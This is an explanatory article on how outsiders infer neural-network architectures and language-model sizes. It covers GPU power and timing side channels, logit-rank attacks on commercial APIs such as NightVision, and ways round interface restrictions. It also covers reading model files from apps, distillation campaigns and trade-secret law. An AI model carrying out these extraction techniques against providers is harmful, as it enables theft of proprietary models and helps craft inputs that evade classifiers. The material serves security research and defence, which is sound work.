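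Other programs running on the same GPU reduced the accuracy only slightly. The tests do not show what a tenant in one partition can learn about another, because the A40 does not support Multi-Instance GPU, but Chaudhuri and colleagues present this result as evidence about partitioned GPUs. They let the GPU cool to 28°C before each recording, although they argue that an attacker watching a continuously running service would not need to.

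They then used the recovered settings to build substitute models. Adversarial examples made on substitutes for two of Google's image models fooled the originals 93 percent of the time on average. They reported no comparison with substitutes that had a different architecture, so it is unclear how much the recovered settings helped.

NVIDIA responded more cautiously than it had about the GH200. It said operators should turn the readings off for security-sensitive uses, including Multi-Instance GPU and confidential computing, and that it was evaluating how much it could safely expose.

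*DeepTheft* (Gao, Qiu and colleagues, 2023), an earlier attack using power readings, came closer to real reconstruction. It used energy readings from the main processor, which arrive 1,000 times a second. The researchers trained neural networks on 50,000 traces from 10,000 architectures. One part of the system divided a new trace into layers, and others estimated each layer's settings. To find the number of filters, the system estimated how much computation the layer required, then calculated the number from that estimate and the layer's other settings.

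On 1,152 architectures that were not in the training data, the system recovered the sequence of layers with 99.75 percent accuracy (measured in edits, as for TPUXtract) and the layer settings with an F1 score of 99.6 percent. It needed only one trace per network. The training architectures came from common families, though, so an unconventional design could be much harder to recover.

Operating systems had already restricted these readings to administrators, but programs inside Docker, a popular container system, could still access them. Gao and colleagues reported this to Docker in July 2023, and Docker set an embargo until September while it prepared a fix.

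### What a match reveals about a closed application

Suppose a company sells a document summariser as its own technology, and a competitor's recording matches Llama 3.2 1B. The competitor knows the probable architecture and can download the public weights. It can also look up the model's known weaknesses and test hostile prompts on its own copy before trying them on the product. If an application sends different kinds of request to different models, recognising the model may also reveal something about the user's request.

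The match does not reveal what the company added: its adapted weights, its instructions to the model, the documents the application uses and the surrounding code. Fingerprinting may not show whether the company adapted the model at all, because an adapted version usually has the same architecture. On the Jetson Nano, Horváth and colleagues found that changing the weights had little effect on the overall trace.

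The GH200 experiment could have tested this with one pair of models, Qwen3-0.6B and its French adaptation, Luth-0.6B-Instruct. But Nazaraliyev and colleagues report only averages over all 20 models. A classifier that recognised the other 18 perfectly and guessed between these two would score 95 percent, so their average of 94 percent does not show that their classifier could tell the two apart.

A competitor might not realise that a company uses a private architecture, because a classifier that must choose one of 20 models will name one even when none is correct. If only half of the applications the competitor records use a listed model, a classifier with 94 percent accuracy on listed models is right for only 47 percent of all the applications, and one with 72 percent accuracy for only 36 percent. The competitor could let the classifier answer "none of these", but would then have to test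 how often it rejects unfamiliar models and how often it wrongly rejects familiar ones.

The competitor also needs to know whose application it has recorded. The delays show that someone on the machine is probably running Llama, but not which customer.

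## The size of a language model estimated through its public interface

The attacks on shared graphics processors could recognise a language model only if the attacker had recorded it beforehand, so they don't work on the private models of the large AI companies, which outsiders cannot run. A customer can still estimate the size of such a model through its public interface, which takes a prompt and returns text. Three numbers describe the size. The width, d, is how many numbers the model uses to represent each token as it passes from layer to layer (papers call it the hidden dimension). The depth, L, is the number of layers, and the parameter count, P, is essentially the total number of weights.

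*Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) recovered the exact width of five OpenAI models, three of them for a dollar or two each. OpenAI and Google then restricted their interfaces. *Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access* (Ellis, Wang and colleagues, 2026) showed that an attack named NightVision can still roughly estimate all three numbers through a more restricted interface, though at a cost of millions of dollars.

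### Why token scores reveal the width

To choose the next token, a language model gives every token in its vocabulary a score. Its last layer produces a list of d numbers, h, and the model multiplies this list by a matrix W that has one row of d weights for each token:

z = W · h

The result, z, contains one score per token. The vocabulary is much larger than the width, d. Meta's first LLaMA models, for example, had vocabularies of 32,000 tokens and widths between 4,096 and 8,192, so a few thousand numbers determined all 32,000 scores.

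Suppose a tiny model has a width of 2 and only five tokens, whose rows in W are (1, 0), (0, 1), (1, 1), (2, −1) and (1, 3). If a prompt leads to h = (1, 2), token E gets a score of 1 × 1 + 3 × 2 = 7. Four prompts might give these scores:

| Prompt | h (hidden from the customer) | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 2) | 1 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 7 |
| 2 | (3, 1) | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
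| 3 | (2, −1) | 2 | −1 | 1 | 5 | −1 |
| 4 | (4, 3) | 4 | 3 | 7 | 5 | 13 |

A customer who sees only the scores can work out that the third row is the second minus the first, and that the fourth is the sum of the first two. Any further prompt would add another combination of those two rows. The rank of a matrix is the size of the largest set of its rows in which no row is a combination of the others, so the rank here is 2, the same as the width. In general, the rank of such a matrix cannot exceed d, and it reaches d once the matrix covers enough different prompts and tokens.

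Real scores contain rounding errors, so no row is an exact combination of the others. Attackers therefore calculate the matrix's singular values, which measure how much each independent pattern contributes, and look for a sudden drop. For an open model with a width of 2,048, Carlini and colleagues found the drop at 2,047. For GPT-2 Small, they found it at 757, and when they examined the model, they found that it effectively uses only 757 of its 768 dimensions.

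Commercial interfaces return log-probabilities instead of raw scores. For a given prompt, each token's log-probability is its raw score minus the same number. Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024), in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, showed that subtracting each row's average removes this number, so the rank argument still holds.

### The 2024 attacks and the restrictions that followed

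At the time, OpenAI's interface returned log-probabilities for only the five most likely tokens, but it let customers add a bias to the score of any token, for instance to stop the model from using a certain word. Carlini and colleagues gave four tokens a large bias, which lifted them into the top five, and then subtracted the bias. The fifth token was the most likely one without any bias, and it served as a common reference point. By working through the vocabulary four tokens at a time, they could fill in a row of the matrix.

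"Stealing Part of a Production Language Model" reports widths of 1,024 for OpenAI's ada model, 2,048 for babbage and 1,536 for babbage-002. The researchers also measured the widths of two versions of gpt-3.5-turbo, for which the queries cost $200 and $800. OpenAI confirmed all five widths but asked them not to publish the two for gpt-3.5-turbo.

Carlini and colleagues also recovered W itself for two models, ada for $4 and babbage for $12. The recovery was exact except for an unknown mixing of the columns, which queries alone cannot resolve. These were trained weights from a commercial product, which the power measurements on graphics processors have not yet yielded. However, W is only the last layer, and they saw no obvious way to recover the other layers. They also left open whether stealing W does more harm than copying a model by training on its answers.

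Finlayson and colleagues found the same weakness independently. They collected nearly 6,000 rows from a later version of gpt-3.5-turbo, and the singular values dropped between indices 4,600 and 4,650. They guessed a width of 4,096, because widths are usually powers of two and faulty rows would raise the estimate. That reasoning is shaky because babbage-002's width of 1,536 is not a power of two. A width of 4,608, which is a multiple of 128 like most widths, would fit the measurement without any faulty rows.

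OpenAI and Google changed their interfaces after Carlini and colleagues warned them. The researchers had suggested, among other things, that providers forbid customers from using a bias and requesting log-probabilities in the same query. This restriction makes the attack about ten times more expensive but not impossible. An attacker can still raise a token's bias until the model returns that token, and the bias required reveals the score. The best version of this method took 3.7 queries per score, compared with a quarter of a query without the restriction.

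Removing the bias altogether seemed safer, because Finlayson and colleagues knew of no way to recover the full set of scores without it. But they pointed out that customers use it to block words and control the output. They preferred to leave the interfaces unchanged, because customers can use the same mathematics to check whether a provider has quietly changed its model. Carlini and colleagues also proposed disguising the width by adding small random dimensions to the last layer, and used this method to make GPT-2 Small appear to have a width of 1,024.

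### Estimating the width without a bias

NightVision needs only the log-probability of each token the model returns, without logit bias or the log-probabilities of alternative tokens. The attacker therefore learns a token's score only when the model outputs that token. To fill a matrix like the one above, the attacker needs scores for the same few thousand tokens after each of several thousand prompts.

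Ellis and colleagues used short strings of random characters, such as Braille, Arabic and emoji, because the model keeps returning the same few tokens for ordinary prompts. Random strings make the next token hard to predict. They also raised the temperature setting, which makes the choice of token more random. With one such string, the 100 most likely tokens then had a combined probability of 14 percent, compared with 34 percent for a more predictable prompt.

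The researchers prepared 20,000 strings for each model and sent each one up to a million times. The matrix still had gaps, so their software repeatedly removed the row or column with the largest share of gaps until no gaps were left. The remaining matrix must have at least d rows and d columns, or its rank cannot reach d. The values decline gradually, without the sharp drop seen in the 2024 attacks, so the software has to estimate where the curve bends and then round up to a multiple of 128.

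Ellis and colleagues tested this on 32 open models with widths from 576 to 4,096. The estimates were off by 23 percent on average. Four were exactly right, and 12 were within 10 percent. For mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their weights for each token, the average error was 9 percent.

NightVision estimated the width exactly for four of the 32 models. Always guessing 2,048 would have been exactly right for eleven of them, but the average error would have been 41 percent, so NightVision's measurements do add information.

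The errors were largest, between 49 and 64 percent, for some Llama, Granite and Qwen models. With Llama 3.1 8B, after a million samples per prompt, the software's search range for the bend was still 1,655 to 3,077, below the model's actual width of 4,096. A wider model needs a larger matrix and therefore more samples. The largest LLaMA model of 2023 already had a width of 8,192, twice the maximum in this test, so the results provide little evidence about the largest commercial models.

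### Estimating the depth from the response time

Before a model can return its first token, it has to process the whole prompt. In each layer, it relates the tokens of the prompt to one another, so doubling the length of a long prompt roughly quadruples this part of the work. Ellis and colleagues approximate the time to the first token as

T ≈ β · L · ℓ² · d + α

where ℓ is the number of tokens in the prompt, β depends mainly on the hardware and software, and α is a fixed overhead. They determine β and α by timing open models whose depth and width they know. They then time the hidden model with prompts of different lengths, insert the estimated width and solve for L.

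Only this part of NightVision uses a side channel. A provider can stop returning log-probabilities, but any customer can still measure the response time. A provider could add delays, but customers would have to wait longer. The response time alone gives only the product of depth and width. By this formula, a model with 32 layers and a width of 4,096 takes as long as one with 64 layers and a width of 2,048, although the first has about twice as many weights. The attacker would have to guess which proportions are more plausible.

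A rule of thumb for the number of parameters in a language model is P ≈ 12 · L · d², where L is the number of layers and d is the width. With d = 4,096 and L = 32, this gives about 6.4 billion parameters. An attacker who knew P but overestimated d by 23 percent would underestimate L by about 34 percent, because 1/1.23² is about 0.66.

NightVision starts from the measured time instead of a known P. Since the time depends on L · d, the same error in d makes L only about 19 percent too low (1/1.23 is about 0.81). Leaving out a negligible term, it then calculates the parameter count as

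P ≈ 2 · V · d + L · (2 + 2k + 3m) · d²

V is the size of the vocabulary, and k and m are proportions within each layer. For Llama 3.1 8B, k is 0.25 and m is 3.5, so each layer has about 13d² weights. The 32 layers have 6.98 billion weights, and the input and output tables for 128,256 tokens add 1.05 billion. The total of 8.03 billion matches the model's actual size. If d is 23 percent too high and L is too low by the same factor, P is 23 percent too high.

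For models with more than three billion parameters, Ellis and colleagues report average errors of up to about 53 percent for both depth and parameter count, assuming the attacker already has an accurate width. When they used NightVision's own width estimates, the average errors were about 40 percent for width, 25 percent for depth and 65 percent for parameter count. The depth error is smaller with the less accurate width, probably because the averages cover different sets of models. For models below three billion parameters, the errors in depth and parameter count often exceeded 100 percent.

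Ellis and colleagues also made the attacker's task easier in their test by using the true vocabulary size and, where they had them, the true proportions within each model's layers. An attacker facing a hidden model would have to use typical values, such as Llama's, which can be badly wrong for mixture-of-experts models. Qwen3-30B-A3B has a width of 2,048 and 48 layers. Even with both numbers correct, the formula with Llama's proportions gives 3.2 billion parameters instead of 30.5 billion. This is close to the 3.4 billion parameters the model uses for each token, but it leaves out most of the model's weights.

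Timing a commercial service would also be harder. Ellis and colleagues ran the models on their own graphics processors and sent one request at a time, whereas a provider may process many customers' requests together, spread a model over several chips or keep requests waiting. The researchers transferred their calibration between two types of NVIDIA processor, with average errors still around 50 percent, but did not test NightVision on a commercial service.

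### What the attack would cost

NightVision needs more than 200 billion tokens for a model with billions of parameters. At an illustrative price of $10 per million tokens, that is more than $2 million. The median budget in the tests was about twice as high, and the largest, about 800 billion tokens, would cost about $8 million. Estimating the model's width uses almost all of these tokens. The timing part needs only 10 million, or $100.

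The number of requests may be a bigger obstacle than the cost. Sending 20,000 prompts a million times each takes 20 billion requests. At 1,000 requests a second, this would take almost eight months, giving the provider plenty of time to notice a customer who keeps sending the same strings of random characters.

Ellis and colleagues estimate that NightVision uses 12 to 190 times as many tokens as the 2024 attack. This understates the difference, because they assume that the older attack collects a score for every token in the vocabulary. Carlini and colleagues had pointed out that scores for slightly more than d tokens are enough to find the width, d. With a width of 4,096 and a vocabulary of 100,000, this would reduce the older attack's token use by a factor of about 24.

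### Which interfaces still return token scores

In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) checked which endpoints return log-probabilities on OpenRouter, a service that gives customers access to models from many providers. Of the 710 model endpoints that responded, 164 (23 percent) did. Most returned 20 per token, while xAI returned eight, and Fireworks AI and Microsoft's Azure returned five. Many OpenRouter endpoints run open models, whose width is already public, so little can be inferred from this share about closed models.

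OpenAI's documentation allows up to 20 alternatives per token, according to *Echoes within the Reasoning* (2026), but this does not apply to all its models. In January 2026, a developer reported in *GPT-5.1/5.2*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, that both models returned log-probabilities with reasoning switched off. By March, another thread, *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, listed an error message that developers could expect from GPT-5 models: "logprobs are not supported with reasoning models."

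Google has been inconsistent about providing log-probabilities. *Unlock Gemini's reasoning* (Dong, 2025) announced them for Gemini models on Google's cloud platform, Vertex AI, more than a year after the 2024 attacks. In 2026, a developer complained in *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?* that the feature had suddenly stopped working for the newer models. J_Kvt, in *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models*, found that Gemini 2.5 Flash returned log-probabilities but Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3.6 Flash did not.

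These are mostly users' reports, and providers can change their interfaces at any time. But if a model returns no log-probabilities, NightVision cannot estimate its width, and the attacker has only the response time to work with.

Interfaces that return 20 alternatives give an attacker more than NightVision assumes, but probably not much more. Repeating a prompt returns the same 20 most likely tokens, and NightVision's matrix needs thousands of tokens. In *Logprobs deprecated for gpt-5 models?*, a forum user says that OpenAI hides the log-probability of a returned token if it is not among the 20 most likely. If so, the attack could fail on such an interface, because the attacker could never see the scores of the rarer tokens, which make up nearly all of the matrix.

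### Estimating size from what a model knows

*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) estimates a model's parameter count from its text answers alone. A model can work out many answers by reasoning, but it has to store obscure facts, such as the year a little-known museum opened. Earlier research suggests that a model can store about two to four bits of factual knowledge per weight, so a model that knows more rare facts needs more weights.

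Li wrote 1,400 questions at seven levels of obscurity and removed 89 that were ambiguous or wrong. To calibrate the test, he put the questions to 93 open models with 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters. Each tenfold increase in size raised the score by about 16 percentage points. When Li left out one model at a time and predicted its size from the others, half of the predictions were within a factor of 1.48, and 86 percent were within a factor of three.

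For a closed model, Li gives an estimate and a range that should contain the true size 90 percent of the time. The range runs from the estimate divided by about 3.2 to the estimate multiplied by about 3.2. For OpenAI's GPT-5.5, the estimate is 4.7 trillion parameters and the range is 1.5 to 15.1 trillion. This range may be too narrow, because only two of the open models had more than a trillion parameters.

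The estimates also depend on how Li scores the answers. His first version put GPT-5.5 at 9.7 trillion parameters, about twice the current figure. Two readers, Sturb and LawrenceC, checked that version in *sanity checking incompressible knowledge probes*. They found that the code inflated the scores of small models, which made the calibration line too flat and the size estimates for the largest models too high. They also judged that about a tenth of the questions were ambiguous or had wrong answers. In response, Li changed the scoring and cleaned up the questions.

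Refusals make the estimates too low, because Li counts "I don't know" as a wrong answer. If a model declines to answer 8 percent of the questions despite knowing the answers, its estimated size is about a third of its real size. Without extended reasoning, the estimate is about 1.3 trillion parameters for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and 236 billion for Opus 4.8. Li attributes the difference to more frequent refusals, not a smaller model, and treats such estimates as lower bounds.

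Li's method doesn't reveal a model's width or depth, but it is a better choice than NightVision for estimating the parameter count alone. Its typical error is a factor of 1.48, meaning an estimate 48 percent too high or 32 percent too low, while NightVision's average error is about 65 percent. This comparison is rough because the two tests used different models and different kinds of average. Li's method also needs only about 1,400 short questions rather than billions of requests. A provider can't prevent it by withholding token scores. It would have to make the model refuse obscure questions, even from customers who want the answers.

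## What a recovered design is worth, and the cheaper ways to get it

A recovered architecture or size estimate matters only if it saves a competitor work or helps an attacker. Recovering an unpublished design that took a long search to find can save a competitor a lot of work. But many products use published designs, so most of their value lies in the weights and training data. Side channels are a poor way to get those. It is usually easier to read the model's file, train a copy on the product's answers or steal from the company directly.

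### Architecture, settings and weights

An architecture determines how many weights a network has and how they are arranged, but not their values. In MalConv, the malware detector that Hong and colleagues reconstructed, each of the two convolutional layers has 128 filters that cover 500 bytes, with four numbers per byte, so each layer learns 128 × 500 × 4 = 256,000 weights from labelled files. A competitor who knows the architecture can train it on newer malware, or on programs for another operating system. The original weights suit the files the company had at the time and become outdated as malware changes, but they work immediately and need no training data.

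Most of the work of developing an architecture goes into designs that fail. Automated searches took from 200 hours on graphics processors for ProxylessNAS to 40,000 for NASNet. Part of the work is choosing the settings for each layer. Hong and colleagues' lookup table had 720 combinations for one of MalConv's convolutional layers, and a competitor who knew only the order of the layers might have to train networks with many of these combinations to find a good one.

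A competitor who knew a model's architecture would still have to pay for the data and a full training run to produce its weights. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, put the training cost of its V3 language model at $5.6 million. The US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) call this figure misleading in a joint advisory because it leaves out the true cost of data that they say DeepSeek extracted from American models.

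Stolen weights would spare the competitor both. They would also help an attacker, who could calculate how each change to an input affects the output instead of guessing from the replies. *A Review of Confidentiality Threats Against Embedded Neural Network Models* (Joud, Moëllic and colleagues, 2021) describes this as a critical risk because it makes adversarial examples much easier to find. The few weights that researchers have recovered from graphics processors are not enough for either purpose.

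### Pre-processing and training data

Even a complete network can be of little use without its pre-processing pipeline. Agyemang, Asante and colleagues (2026), in *Harvesting Apple's Orchard*, collected 1,137 model files from Apple's operating systems. One contained a 21-layer network that sorts text messages for US users into promotional and transactional. The researchers could run it, but they did not find the software that converts messages into its numerical input, so they had to invent numbers for each character. When they tried to fool the network, they could therefore report the result only as an approximate upper bound for the real filter.

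Building a pipeline mainly takes engineering time, and a small mistake in copying it can spoil the result. *SoK: Attack and Defense Landscape of Mobile On-device AI Systems* (Huang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of AI on phones, describes an attack that affects a network's performance by changing how the app resizes, rotates or normalises images, without changing the network itself.

Training data is often expensive because people have to collect and label it. Side channels that reveal the architecture reveal almost nothing about the training data. Weights can reveal some of it, since language models sometimes memorise passages from their training text. An attacker can also test whether a particular example was in the training data, which in a medical dataset might reveal that someone has a disease. But according to Joud and colleagues, the best possible test needs only a measure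 of how well the network predicted the example, so knowing the weights doesn't help.

### Inputs that also fool the original

*Neural Network Model Extraction Attacks in Edge Devices by Hearing Architectural Hints* (Hu, Liang and colleagues, 2019) measured how much more often adversarial examples made on a surrogate model fool the original when the two have the same architecture.

Their attacker holds a device with a graphics processor and watches the connections between its chips. The attacker sees when each computation starts and ends and which memory addresses it uses, but not the data. A recognition method borrowed from speech software turns these observations into a list of layers. The method works because layers tend to follow one another in familiar patterns, as words do in a sentence. In the experiment, the researchers imitated these signals with NVIDIA's profiling tool instead of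 tapping the connections.

The hidden network was ResNet18, an image classifier. The attack recovered its sequence of layers with two small errors, a missing normalisation layer and an extra ReLU. Hu and colleagues then made adversarial images using four surrogates at a time. The images had to make ResNet18 choose a particular wrong class, which is harder than making it choose just any wrong class.

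| Architecture of the four surrogates | Success rate |
|---|---|
| A mixture of unrelated designs | 14.6% |
| VGG family | 18.1% |
| DenseNet family | 25.5% |
| Other members of the ResNet family | 43% |
| The architecture recovered by the attack | 75.9% |

Knowing only the network's family raised the success rate from at most 25.5 percent to 43 percent, about a third of the total improvement, and knowing the architecture more exactly accounted for the rest. But the ResNet group contained only versions larger than ResNet18. An attacker who had identified ResNet18 by fingerprinting could have used the public design directly. The experiment shows that a close match helps, but not that reconstructing a design works better than recognising it.

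The test also had only one victim, a convolutional network that was already well known in 2019. Later results don't isolate the effect of the architecture. Chaudhuri and colleagues, for example, tested no surrogates with the wrong architecture. Huang and colleagues describe an attack in which researchers identified the public models that Android apps had started from and used similar models to fool 38 of 53 apps (72 percent). But these attackers had the public models' weights as well as their architecture.

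Other researchers covered by the same survey trained surrogate models on an app's answers, without recovering its design, and also used them to fool the original. An attacker can therefore succeed without knowing the architecture, and it is unclear how much knowing it still helps against current models.

Huang and colleagues point out that a phone's user normally controls the network's input, which makes such attacks less practical. Malware and spam writers don't face this obstacle, because they create the input themselves. Even without a surrogate, Agyemang and colleagues used invisible characters to change how Apple's Indian-English message filter classified 13 of 20 test messages.

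### When the architecture is already public

Most architectures are arguably hardly worth stealing. Developers of phone apps often reuse public models, as Huang and colleagues note, and even Apple's files included VGG-16 and CREPE, a published network for detecting musical pitch. An attacker who spent weeks reconstructing VGG-16 would end up with a design that anyone can download. For such products, it is more useful to learn which public model the company started from, because that model may provide most of the weights.

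The argument is weaker for companies that design their own networks. A company might pay for an automated search to find a network that runs well on its chip, then keep the result private. Agyemang and colleagues also recovered the design of the network that detects Siri's wake word, a five-layer transformer with 163 outputs. Apple had published only high-level descriptions of the system.

The developers of the largest language models treat even their models' basic dimensions as secrets. How OpenAI and Google reacted to Carlini and colleagues' attack shows that they wanted to protect this information, but it does not show how much money a competitor could save with it. A competitor who knew the width, depth and parameter count would still lack the training data and most of the methods.

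The sceptic is probably right about most phone apps and many small devices. Architecture inference is a more serious threat to the smaller number of products whose design was expensive to find and remains unpublished.

### Reading the model's file

An app that runs a neural network on a phone has to include the network, so anyone can install the app and look for the file, which normally contains both the architecture and the weights. In *Mind Your Weight(s)* (2021), Sun and colleagues examined how well Android apps protect these files. According to the summary in *NeuroDeX* (2025), 41 percent of the apps that used machine learning did not protect their models at all, and the researchers could still extract the models from 66 percent of those that did. If that second figure holds for all the protected apps, about 80 percent were exposed (0.41 + 0.59 × 0.66).

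Encryption often fails because the app has to decrypt the network before running it. An attacker who controls the phone can then copy the network from memory. Some tools also reuse the app's own code for preparing inputs, which solves the problem that Agyemang and colleagues had with Apple's filter. One of them, DeMistify, ran 82.73 percent of the models it was tried on, according to *NeuroDeX*.

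Recent cases show that large companies also leave models readable. Of the 1,137 files from Apple's systems, 368 (32 percent) contained weights that the researchers' software classified as unencrypted. Many came from system images that Apple distributes publicly, so an attacker would not need the device. The figure counts copies of the same model on different platforms separately. It may also be somewhat too high, because the software judged the weight files from small samples and found only constant values in 43 of the 281 files of raw numbers.

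In another case, Guyomard, Mauvisseau and Paindavoine (2025) of the company Skyld AI extracted the network from SafetyCore, an Android service that detects sensitive images. Their paper, *Breaking SafetyCore*, also shows how someone could manipulate the network to avoid detection.

By comparison, TPUXtract needed specialised equipment and about three hours for each layer, and it recovered no weights. But reading files does not always work. Huang and colleagues call model theft from phones "far from trivial", because some developers use their own encryption and frameworks. An outsider has no files to read when the network runs only on the company's servers.

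### Training on the product's answers

Competitors can copy much of what a server-based model does by training their own model on its answers, a technique called distillation. These answers replace part of the expensive training data. Distillation also has legitimate uses, and AI companies routinely distil their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones.

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has accused several Chinese companies of doing this. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), it said that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had made 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Its *Threat intelligence report September 2026* describes a campaign by operators affiliated with Alibaba, with more than 151 million exchanges between May and July. According to Anthropic, Alibaba used the answers to train its Qwen models, especially for programming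 and long tasks.

The Alibaba campaign used less than 1 percent as many requests as NightVision needs just to estimate a language model's width, although each exchange may have been much longer. Anthropic says it achieved significant improvements in its own experiments with fewer exchanges than these campaigns collected.

Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses, but the NSA, CISA and FBI make similar accusations against six Chinese companies, including Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot. The agencies say distillation considerably shortened development and reduced costs, and describe it as the core of these companies' AI strategy. They do not say how much money it saved. *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (EconoTimes, 2026) also notes that neither the agencies nor Anthropic measured how much China's wider AI sector depends on distillation.

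Distillation does not reveal the original model's architecture, but the copy can use a published design instead. This supports the sceptic's view that a competitor who wants a model's abilities may have little use for its architecture.

### Insiders and intruders

An employee may have access to the code, training data and weights. In early 2026, a jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google software engineer, of economic espionage and stealing AI trade secrets. The stolen files concerned the chips and software Google uses to train and run its models, rather than one network's weights.

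In August, a federal judge overturned part of the conviction (Reuters, *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*, 2026), acquitting Ding of espionage but upholding the conviction for a theft that the judge called "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble" (Law360, *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*). Ding is appealing, and the US State Department has since sanctioned his business network (MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*). If the judge's description is right, taking secrets from inside a company can require much less skill than measuring a chip.

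Outsiders can also break into a company's systems. Fireworks, which runs AI models for other companies, suffered two breaches in October 2026. Greig (2026) reports in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* that the second began at a cloud provider hosting the company's research machines. From there, the intruders reached Fireworks's development machines and obtained datasets and other AI-related data. The article does not mention stolen weights, but the case shows that intruders can reach a company's secrets through its suppliers.

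### No documented theft through a side channel

These sources document no case in which someone used a side channel to steal a network from a commercial product. Huang and colleagues list only research attacks. *Protecting On-Device AI Inference* (Tsiatsikas, Fakis and colleagues, 2026) reviews 71 papers on attacks and defences and reports no real theft through a side channel either. Researchers have shown that commercial chips leak, but they attacked networks they had loaded themselves.

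This is weak evidence that no such theft has happened, because the attacks leave few traces. A competitor can buy a camera and measure it in a private laboratory without the manufacturer ever knowing. An attacker's program on a shared machine can look like an ordinary job. Distillation, by contrast, leaves a record of millions of requests on the provider's servers, which is how Anthropic could trace the campaigns. Employees and intruders also tend to leave records when they copy files.

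A lack of reports is weaker evidence that an attack hasn't happened when the attack is hard to detect. Suppose, using invented numbers, that someone starts out thinking there is a 20 percent chance that a side-channel theft has happened. If such a theft had only a 10 percent chance of becoming public, the lack of reports should lower the estimate to about 18 percent. If it had an 80 percent chance, the estimate should fall to about 5 percent.

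The lack of reports also doesn't show how often people read model files on their own phones, since doing so leaves no trace on the company's systems either. The known cases come from researchers who chose to publish them.

The better reason to think side-channel theft is rare is that most thieves would gain too little from it. It requires expertise and often special equipment, and usually yields an architecture without weights, while the other routes can provide a working model. It makes more sense against a device that protects its files and memory well but runs an unusual, unpublished design. If companies protect their files, accounts and internal systems better, side channels could become more attractive.

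## Whether the law protects a design learned by measurement

If someone measures a closed application and copies its design, the company would most likely claim that they took a trade secret. Lawyers interviewed for Law360's *In AI Race, Trade Secret Suits Become Popular Safeguard* say AI companies turn to such suits partly because they have few other ways to protect their intellectual property. The outcome probably depends more on whose machine the person measured than on how they measured it. Someone who buys a device and measures it is probably within the law in both the US and the EU, while a cloud customer who spies on a co-tenant probably is not. Whether a customer who only sends queries is within the law depends on the terms of use and on whether the customer lied to get access. None of the court cases below involves a side channel, so all three answers are inferences.

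### What the company has to prove

Under US law, technical information of almost any kind is a trade secret if its owner has taken reasonable measures to keep it secret and it has economic value because competitors do not know it and cannot readily discover it by proper means (18 U.S.C. § 1839, *Definitions*, 2021). WIPO, the UN's intellectual-property agency, summarises the EU's definition in similar terms. Under the EU definition, well-known components can form a secret if their precise configuration is not generally known.

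Nearly all neural networks consist of standard layers, but an unpublished arrangement of those layers can qualify as a trade secret. VGG-16 doesn't qualify because anyone can download it, although the fact that a particular product uses it might. A company that ships its network in an unencrypted file would struggle to show that it took reasonable measures to keep the network secret.

The condition that competitors can't readily discover the information could become harder to meet as measurement gets cheaper. TPUXtract is slow and needs specialised equipment, so a court would probably not consider a design on an Edge TPU easy to discover. If a cheap tool could recover one in an afternoon, the design might stop being a trade secret as soon as the product went on sale.

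The company must also prove misappropriation, which in US law includes acquiring a secret by improper means and using a secret acquired that way. Section 1839 lists theft, bribery, misrepresentation, breach of a duty to maintain secrecy, and espionage "through electronic or other means" as improper means. It excludes reverse engineering and independent derivation. Recording a chip's emissions could count as either espionage or reverse engineering, and the section defines neither term.

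### The buyer who measures a device

A person who buys a camera and measures its emissions on a laboratory bench has a strong case for calling this reverse engineering. EU law is just as favourable. Article 3 of Directive 2016/943 permits people to observe, study, disassemble and test a product if it is available to the public, or if they lawfully possess it and have no valid legal duty to limit what they learn from it.

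The manufacturer can try to create such a duty with a licence that forbids reverse engineering. Read literally, Article 3 applies the duty only in the second situation, so anyone could study a camera on open sale whatever its licence says. But the preamble to the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2016/943* (2016) calls reverse engineering of a lawfully acquired product lawful "except when otherwise contractually agreed", and adds that the law can limit such contracts. The answer may therefore differ between member states.

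In the US, a buyer who breaks the licence could face a claim for breach of contract. It is less clear that this would make the reverse engineering improper, because the statute refers to a duty to maintain secrecy, which is different from a promise not to measure a device. A contract also binds only the people who agreed to it, which may not include someone who buys the camera second-hand.

Computer-misuse law changes little here. The main US statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), prohibits accessing a computer without authorisation, and the camera's owner does not need anyone else's permission to use it.

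Anti-circumvention law could matter more. The US Digital Millennium Copyright Act prohibits bypassing technical locks on copyrighted works, such as encrypted software. Recording a chip's emissions from outside the device doesn't bypass a lock. But the attacker in TPUXtract also has to run other networks on the chip to make templates for comparison, and on a camera with locked software this might mean breaking the lock. The attacker could avoid the problem by making the templates on a development board with the same chip.

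### Aerial photographs and the co-tenant

The co-tenant has not bought the network or any device that contains it. Du Pont v. Christopher (1970), which WIPO publishes in full, is the best-known case about spying from a place where the spy is allowed to be. DuPont was building a plant in Texas to make methanol by a secret process. In March 1969, two photographers working for an undisclosed client took sixteen pictures of the plant from an aeroplane. The plant had no roof yet, and DuPont said a skilled person could work out the process from the pictures.

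The photographers argued that they had flown in public airspace, broken no aviation rule and betrayed nobody's confidence. The judges answered that a method can be improper even if it is otherwise legal. Under the Texas law they applied, a competitor may discover a process through its own research or by reverse engineering the finished product, but may not take it without permission while the owner is using reasonable precautions to keep it secret. They decided only that DuPont's claim could go ahead.

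A co-tenant would probably make the photographers' argument, because the spying program runs on a virtual machine the co-tenant pays for, times only its own reads and never opens the victim's memory. If a court followed du Pont, that defense would not be enough.

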